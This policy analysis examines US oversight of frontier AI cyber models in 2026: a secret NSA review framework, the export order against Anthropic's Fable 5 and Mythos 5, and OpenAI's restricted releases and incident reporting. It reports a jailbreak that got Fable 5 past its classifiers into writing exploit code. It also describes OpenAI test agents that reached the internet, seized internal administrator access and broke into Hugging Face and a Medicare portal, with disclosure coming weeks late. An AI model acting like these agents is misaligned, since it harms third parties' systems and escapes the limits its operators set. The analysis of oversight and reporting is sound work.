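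Congress could replace both schemes with a legal duty to submit models for testing, an option the Congressional Research Service raised in July. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised to investigate AI companies, though it is unclear what a law would require.

### The dispute over secrecy

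Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling". He wrote that the government can't regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the process with the approval of drugs and vehicles, where the government publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts and independent experts can examine.

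Outsiders cannot judge the quality of a test they cannot see. The benchmark might be so easy that every new model passes the threshold, and the label would then not distinguish between them. Or it might miss a dangerous skill, and officials would then tell hospitals and banks that they had more time than they did. Outsiders know that The Last Ones has no active defenders only because UK AISI published that weakness.

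The administration has said little in its own defence. An official told Axios that just because something is unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast" it. Semafor makes a better case for secrecy, arguing that the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which helps with both attack and defence and is best kept private. It also says critics expect too much, since no test can yet certify a model as safe.

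A published benchmark could help adversaries by showing them which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous or which systems it worries about. Developers could also train a model on the published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the score would then be a poor measure of how the model handles new ones.

But this argument applies much better to the test questions than to the rest of the process. A foreign hacker gains nothing from learning how many days a review can last, how a company can appeal, or which agency has to delete its copy of the model afterwards. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raises the further problem that the order came just before reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its own findings. The government was therefore adding a secret test while withholding the results of more open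 testing.

De Mooy suggests a compromise based on export controls. For decades the government has published thresholds for sensitive products, such as the length of encryption keys or the performance of processors, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could similarly describe the kinds of cyber ability that make a model qualify, and publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Developers could plan around a description such as "can break into a defended network without human help", although it is less precise than a key length and they would argue with officials about borderline cases. The yearly figures would show whether anyone is using the framework.

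Secrecy still leaves some security risks. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. The framework's rules for protecting the models are among its unpublished terms, so outsiders can't judge how well they work.

### The NSA's two roles

The NSA defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. Defense One relays a New York Times report, based on current and former officials, that the agency has used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and has evaluated how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

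This experience makes the NSA a good judge of a model's cyberattack risk. Its staff know which steps of an attack are hard and can compare what the model does with methods they have seen real attackers use, including some they can't discuss in public. CAISI would struggle to match that on its small budget.

Section 3 sets no deadline for the government to report flaws it finds with a covered model. The NSA might, for example, run a model on a widely used firewall during its 30 days of access and discover a zero-day. If it tells the maintainer, everyone can install the patch, including the foreign ministries the NSA would like to spy on. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can use it against those ministries, but every American hospital with the same firewall stays exposed. The government has for years had a process for weighing such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but section 3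 doesn't mention it.

For up to 30 days, the NSA may have the model while the firewall's maker does not. Once trusted partners get the model, they are likely to find many of the same flaws, as happened with Linux, so a secret flaw would lose its value sooner than it used to. This gives the agency less reason to keep flaws secret for years, but more reason to use them quickly or to prefer that partners get the model later.

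The NSA judges whether a model is dangerous, but it also wants to use the models, so it has an interest in where the threshold goes. A lower threshold makes more models eligible for early access, and Kosiba has said he wants all of them. A presidential memorandum of 5 June adds to this interest by requiring national security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay.

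This conflict has some limits. The Treasury and CISA help design the process, and both have reasons to want flaws patched. Developers can also stop cooperating if they think the NSA is abusing their trust. The conflict also predates the order, since the NSA was already using Mythos in April. There is no public evidence that the agency has withheld a flaw it found while reviewing a model under the framework, but the reviews are secret, so there probably wouldn't be any even if it had.

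### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu makes two proposals and would keep the classified benchmark.

She first wants the Defense Department to appoint independent assessors from its federally funded research centres, which are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Her candidates are centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. The centres already have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers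 for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use.

Review by assessors with security clearances is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can judge a secret test. They could examine the tasks, repeat some of the runs and tell officials if the threshold made no sense, without publishing anything useful to an attacker. This would do little for public confidence unless the assessors also published a short unclassified opinion.

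It does less to address the NSA's conflict of interest. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and pays for much of their work, and the NSA itself sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The laboratories would be independent of Anthropic and OpenAI but not of the agency they were checking. An assessor could more easily criticise the agency if it also reported to Congress or an inspector general.

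Liu admits that assessors would add time and cost. Because there are only 30 days for each model, it would make sense for them to check the benchmark in advance and review a sample of the NSA's decisions afterwards.

Her second proposal is for NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A company that runs a power grid or maintains widely used software might qualify. This addresses the danger that officials will choose partners for political reasons. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress imagines officials granting one political party early access to a model before an election and refusing the other. With published criteria,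 a rejected organisation could at least show that it met them. The criteria would work better if officials also had to give reasons for each refusal.

Neither proposal covers what the NSA does with the flaws it finds. Even if an assessor confirmed that the benchmark was sound, and every trusted partner deserved its place, the agency could still keep secret a zero-day in a firewall that all the partners use. A separate rule could require the NSA to report any flaw it finds during a review to the software's maintainer within a fixed number of days, unless officials outside the agency agree to an exception.

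## When the US government limited or delayed a release

In June 2026, before the executive order's review process existed, the US government restricted new models from two developers. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI later held back two more models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, but the public evidence suggests it made those decisions itself.

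### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had applied to any model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

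Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look harmful. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless as well, and calls this a safety margin. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore get only routine help that the margin was blocking, or may get help that would be useful to an attacker. Anthropic and the government soon disagreed about which had happened.

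Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported, citing a person close to the company, that the government had also approved the release. No law required such approval, so this may only mean that the testers raised no objection.

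Officials then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, would neither confirm nor deny this when a House member asked him in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

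Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence to export either model or to give access to any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and it threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

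Accounts of the government's reasons differ. Anthropic said that evening that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had only described a jailbreak verbally. Reuters saw a copy three days later and reported that Lutnick cited a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting the models. Both accounts can be true. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick named this risk in the letter but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The jailbreak probably prompted the order, and the risk of foreign military-intelligence use was its legal ground.

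Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. In its own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, attackers could still use other models to do everything in Amazon's report after Fable 5 went offline. But the tests don't show what else someone could have done with the jailbreak, and officials had to decide within days of the launch, when the risk was less clear.

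The administration says it acted because Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that if the government recalled models over every narrow jailbreak, developers would have to stop releasing new models.

Many security professionals agreed with the company. On 14 June they sent an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the restrictions. Reuters reported more than 80 signatories, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported more than 120. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for details of the department's legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria (*Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency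 on Frontier AI Export Controls*, Sam Liccardo's office, 2026).

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards. Officials could choose who used it, whereas Anthropic had built Fable 5 for anyone.

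On 30 June Commerce withdrew the remaining controls. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Users got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad, so some defenders may have waited longer for Mythos 5 than the public did for Fable 5.

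By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also interrupts ordinary users' harmless coding and debugging more often.

Anthropic also says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government, because the jailbreak justified action only if the old safeguards were too weak. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. But the account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, and without a published evaluation, outsiders can't tell what CAISI advised before the order.

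According to Spencer Fane's account of Lutnick's withdrawal letter, Anthropic committed in return to detect and address security risks, work with officials on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change". The letter does not define those circumstances or guarantee Anthropic a hearing first.

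Anthropic separately offered to cooperate with the government considerably more than it had before. It offered earlier access to its models and their safeguards, with its own staff available to help evaluators. It also promised computing power for government tests and research, and said it would join the Treasury's vulnerability clearinghouse.

It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale would help officials judge such claims quickly, but they would need to check the scores themselves because the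 companies benefit from low ones.

### Whether Commerce had the authority

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation also lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular item when there is an unacceptable risk of foreign military-intelligence users getting it. Officials call this notice an "is-informed" letter.

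The Commerce Department can send such a letter privately and quickly. Kessler told Congress that the letter to Anthropic had no interagency review and did not need one, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications. Skipping the review made sense if the threat was urgent, but it also meant that one department could take a model off the market without the agreement of the offices that had been consulting its developer.

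It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives the model's answers but not its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls. Congress was also considering a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

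Commerce could answer that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by distillation, in which they ask it a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned about this. But Harvard Law Review points out that the regulations handle a similar problem with ordinary software differently. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as an export, even though a programmer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

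The order was also much broader than the danger it cited. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. That concern was reasonable, but officials probably used a law that did not fit it.

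Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, so the case may end without a ruling on whether the order was legal. If it does, the department could threaten another developer with the same power.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said that OpenAI had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before the order against Anthropic, and had shown the White House what the model could do. The source said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) more cautiously describes the flagship version as better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks, and places it below the Critical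 cyber level in the company's safety framework.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI for a limited release: Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy and Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Public accounts of the request do not mention any legal authority for it.

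But Lutnick, who had just used such a power against Anthropic, also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Wednesday 24 June. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) relays a blunter account, also from unnamed sources, in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model publicly without approval. The accounts are compatible, because a developer could easily take the message Axios describes as a warning.

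OpenAI opened a limited preview on Friday 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that 20 partners were to get access. In public, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' names with the government. But The Decoder, relaying a report by The Information, says Altman told employees in a memo that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The memo is probably the more accurate account, because Altman had less reason to play down the government's role to his own staff.

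OpenAI objected to the arrangement in the post announcing it. The company said this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the public, businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI had agreed to the arrangement because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks.

OpenAI also had its own reasons for a phased release. It wanted to see whether its safeguards would interfere with legitimate work, and it acknowledged that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model. It might therefore have held a short preview even without the request, but it very likely wouldn't have asked officials to approve each customer.

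CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to a source in a July report by Axios. Late on 7 July, the company announced that it would release the model two days later and expanded the preview worldwide in the meantime (Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

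Axios' source described the decision as a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected the term, saying, "No such permission is required or granted," and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies." The official was right that the June executive order created no licensing requirement, but the statement is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo or with Lutnick's announcement a week earlier that officials had approved Fable 5.

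### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

In August OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because its own safety tests had found that the model had hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 1 September the company placed Astra at its Critical cyber level, above High. It released the model that month but restricted its most powerful cyber functions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

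Government reviewers may have seen Astra before its release, since it was an obvious candidate for the White House's new early-access framework. But there seems to be no public report of officials asking OpenAI to delay the model, approving its customers or threatening export controls. The framework is secret, so the lack of reports doesn't rule out a government role. Based on the public evidence, OpenAI delayed the model because of its own tests and safety rules.

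OpenAI placed even more restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical. On 5 November, it released the model to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised work such as penetration testing (simulated attacks that an organisation commissions on its own systems). *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the limit to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the company planned to give all approved Daybreak Red customers access over the following weeks, and does not mention any government role.

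OpenAI had already used the model to search for flaws itself. It reported 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated high severity. It also said the model had helped build working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

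Reports differ on how many of these flaws had patches. The Vanguard USA cites a CyberScoop report that the software's owners had patched all of them. NDTV reports only that Mozilla had begun to release fixes and that OpenAI had sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. NDTV's version seems more likely, because maintainers were slow to fix the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

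Here a developer used a limited release for its intended purpose without any known government request. But a company can drop its own limits at any time, for instance if a competitor releases a similar model and starts taking its customers.

### When a request is hard to refuse

OpenAI could legally have refused to limit GPT-5.6. But the request came within two weeks of the order that took Anthropic's models offline, and Lutnick was involved in both. Altman had good reason to think a refusal might bring a similar order.

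Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process. Spencer Fane argues that this threat makes the process coercive in practice.

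The threat can work even if a court would eventually reject the government's legal argument, because a developer starts losing customers as soon as it takes a model offline, long before a lawsuit is decided. In Anthropic's case, the customer sued 11 days after the order, and Anthropic had its models back about a week after that. A developer in that position would often do better to negotiate than to sue, especially if it expected to need the government's goodwill for its next release.

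OpenAI might have agreed even without the threat, since it had consulted officials early and had some safety reasons of its own for a preview. The June order may also have influenced its later caution with Astra, because Commerce has less reason to step in when a company restricts a dangerous model itself. But OpenAI set the later limits under its own safety framework and could presumably change them without asking Lutnick.

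Anthropic's experience also shows that consulting the government does not protect a developer from an order. If Reuters is right, the company had tested Fable 5 with officials and got their approval, but had to withdraw the model three days after launch. Lutnick may have insisted that every relevant agency approve GPT-5.6 because of this. It would help developers to know which agencies must approve a model and how long each one has to object.

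Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that officials should be able to stop unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. A law could let officials act within hours in an emergency but require them to give written reasons soon afterwards and let the company appeal.

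### Whether delay helps defenders

The case for delay is strongest when a model can do something attackers can't do with the tools they already have. Once the model is public, a government can't undo what attackers learn from it. A delay gives testers time to find weaknesses in the safeguards. It also gives defenders time to patch, provided they can use the model before it is released to everyone else.

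The thirteen-day delay to GPT-5.6 was useful mainly for checking the model and its safeguards. It gave CAISI enough time to run more tests, but probably did not allow for much patching, since maintainers had fixed only a small share of the vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview after six weeks. Most hospitals and water companies also could not have used GPT-5.6 to search their own systems, because access was limited to about 20 organisations.

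The order against Anthropic was harder to justify on these grounds. It cut off partners who were using Mythos 5 for defence, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5. Officials could have asked Anthropic to suspend only Fable 5, or to send that model's cybersecurity requests to a weaker one until the company had fixed the problem. Either step would have dealt with the jailbreak while disrupting defenders much less.

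Some attackers can avoid these restrictions by using open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Security researchers have complained that limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against such attackers, according to The Vanguard USA. This objection gets stronger the longer a delay lasts, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones on UK AISI's cyber tests. In August many defenders were also getting frequent refusals from frontier models, according to Axios, so access to a model did not guarantee that they could use it for their work.

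Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that arbitrary and unexplained export controls would lead companies to delay new models, and that every model will have vulnerabilities that need patching. He is right that a government can't wait for perfect safeguards. But imperfect safeguards are also a reason to release the most capable cyber models in stages, since some users will get past them. A short delay is easier to defend if officials say what they are testing and when they will finish, and if maintainers of widely used software already have the model.

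## Telling governments about cyber incidents

On 11 July 2026, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, AI agents in one of the company's internal tests started breaking into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which officials had just reviewed. But agents running on a more capable research model carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI had no plans to release that model, so a consultation tied to a launch would not have covered it.

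### Harm before a release

The 30 days of government access under the June executive order come just before a model goes to trusted partners. By then the developer may have run the model for months, often with the safeguards off to test its cyber skills. A model that reaches the internet during such a test can damage a real company's systems before anyone has set a release date. The risk is much the same whether the developer or a contractor runs the test.

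Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies often disclosed such cases weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Officials therefore can't assume they have heard about every case.

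In the review before GPT-5.6's release, officials wanted to know what the model could do and whether its safeguards worked. They could have been satisfied on both points and still known little about how safely OpenAI ran its own tests. European reporting requirements may have a similar gap. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, they may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the breach.

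### How notice of the Hugging Face breach travelled

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and stopped it. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. It also said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's internal systems. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that the attacker had taken the same credentials. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report of 26 August. Security Affairs, relaying a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says the two companies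 first spoke about the breach on or around 20 July, which fits OpenAI's account if the customer enquiry doesn't count.

OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July, but it is less clear when it told officials. A spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, and an unnamed person said it had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach (Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*). On 23 July a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed (CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). OpenAI could hardly have reported its own role before 20 July, so the government probably learned of it between 20 and 23 July.

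For at least four days, then, law enforcement had a report of an attack by an unknown attacker, while the records identifying the attacker were on OpenAI's computers. Some members of Congress seem to have relied on public sources for longer. On 31 July, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Their letter's footnotes cite OpenAI's blog and press reports.

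OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that one of its teams had noticed test models reaching the open internet in late May. On 27 June staff investigated another alert and decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI reported a flaw in that system to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

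### The Medicare portal

Notification took much longer in the Australian case. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. On 6 October the company admitted that its response had not been good enough.

OpenAI therefore notified the Australian government 84 days after the access. It discovered the access in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, depending on the exact date, and then took another 10 to 40 days to notify the government. Its admission came 26 days after the notice.

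| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First access | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learns of its role | 20 July (9 days later) | August (44 to 74 days later) |
| OpenAI tells the affected organisation | 20 July (9 days later) | 10 September (84 days later) |
| A government learns of OpenAI's role | Probably 20 to 23 July (9 to 12 days later) | 10 September (84 days later) |

The delay after the discovery is harder to excuse than the delay before it. Although OpenAI may have needed time to work out what the model had done and which office to tell, in July it had told Hugging Face the day it found the link, before it understood most of what had happened.

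Hugging Face also detected the attack itself, and had contained it and replaced two of the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI called. An organisation that doesn't notice an intrusion has to rely on the developer to tell it. Until then, it can't search its logs for what the model accessed, close the route the model used, or warn the people whose records it holds.

### The October reporting practices

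On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train or test AI agents. CAISI helped write them. The practices build on the government's existing guidance for handling cybersecurity incidents, according to ExecutiveGov.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence") as one in which an agent takes significant actions without being instructed to, and those actions compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

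The National Law Review distinguishes a control incident from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, whether or not it harms anyone else's computers. For example, an agent that makes an unauthorised payment could cause a control incident. If a criminal tricks an agent into attacking a hospital, however, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the attack is a cybersecurity incident for the hospital but not a control incident for the developer.

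The Hugging Face breach would count as both kinds. OpenAI had told its agents to find and use software flaws, but only to solve the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The agents' access to the internet in late May would probably count as a control incident too, even without a victim. An agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May looks like a near-miss. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident is "significant", and the word is open to interpretation.

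Three of the ten practices cover reporting:

- **Affected organisations.** The developer tells everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those that were only a step on the way to the final target. It gives their security staff timelines and transcripts of what the agent did.
- **Government.** The developer first makes any report that the law requires, including cybersecurity reports to CISA and law enforcement. It can then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should explain why the agent acted as it did, as well as what it broke into.
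- **The public.** The developer publishes information when and where it has to.

A week after first announcing the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The owners of those services needed to know too, even though none of them was the target.

The practices add no legal duty, and existing American law leaves gaps. CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The duty depends on detailed regulations, and in February 2026 CISA was still asking industry for comments as it resumed work on them, according to Byte Back (2026). The law is also aimed at organisations that suffer attacks, so it is a poor fit for a developer whose model carries one out. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers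 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defined those incidents narrowly, mostly around deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

The practices may still gain some legal force. The National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, so a company that ignored them might have to explain why in court.

They are also written for American agencies. A foreign government would hear from a developer only if it owned an affected system, as Australia's did, or had a separate arrangement, such as the AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September.

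### The task force and the 2015 law

At its first meeting, President Trump's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, planned procedures for developers to warn the government early and to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks systematically. The members did not discuss new laws or regulations, according to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*, which relays a report by NDTV.

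The task force discussed the subject again on 12 November. Its vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members also discussed how critical infrastructure providers could disclose vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences". This account comes from an administration spokesperson's statement reported by CNA.

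As described, the legal protection would go to banks, hospitals and power companies, while AI developers would get the reporting standards. This would help officials learn about attacks from the victims, but would do little to encourage a developer to admit that its own model carried out an attack.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives some protection to companies that share warnings. It covers technical signs of an attack, such as the address it came from, and the measures that stop it. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the main protections. Sharing this information doesn't break antitrust law, and companies keep their trade secret protection and the confidentiality of their lawyers' advice. The public can't obtain the information through freedom of information requests, and federal agencies can use it only for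 cybersecurity.

These rules would protect OpenAI from being sued for describing its agents' methods to CISA, but they would not stop Hugging Face from suing over the break-in.

Congress has not renewed the law for the long term. It expired in October 2025 and again early in 2026, and Congress revived it for a few months each time. In September 2026 Congress extended it again, until 11 December, in a temporary government funding bill, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports. Industry associations had warned in July that a lapse would put the Treasury's Gold Eagle clearinghouse at risk, because companies rely on the law's protections when they report vulnerabilities to it.

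The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the cyber information-sharing law through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)).

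The defence bill has run into trouble for other reasons, mainly the war with Iran and the bill's cost (Jewish Insider, *So much to do, so little time*, 2026). On 3 December Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a package of temporary government funding that may also include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that senators were still negotiating the text. The package could renew the 2015 law for years, extend it for a few more weeks or leave it out. Companies can't plan a reporting system around legal protection that may disappear within days.

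### Why companies stay silent

Liability is probably the strongest reason for a developer not to report an incident. A developer that reports a break-in by its model gives the victim evidence for a lawsuit and may give prosecutors evidence of a crime. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record could not tell whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

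Companies therefore involve lawyers early. The National Law Review advises companies to run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, which helps keep the findings out of court. OpenAI used outside lawyers, and experts including the security firm CrowdStrike assisted them. Involving lawyers is a sensible precaution, but it gives a company a reason to hold back its findings until the lawyers have read them.

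Voluntary reporting can also hurt the reputation of careful developers. A developer that watches its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and if it reports them all, customers may conclude that its models are more dangerous. Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem, because competitors that found the same problems would have to report them too.

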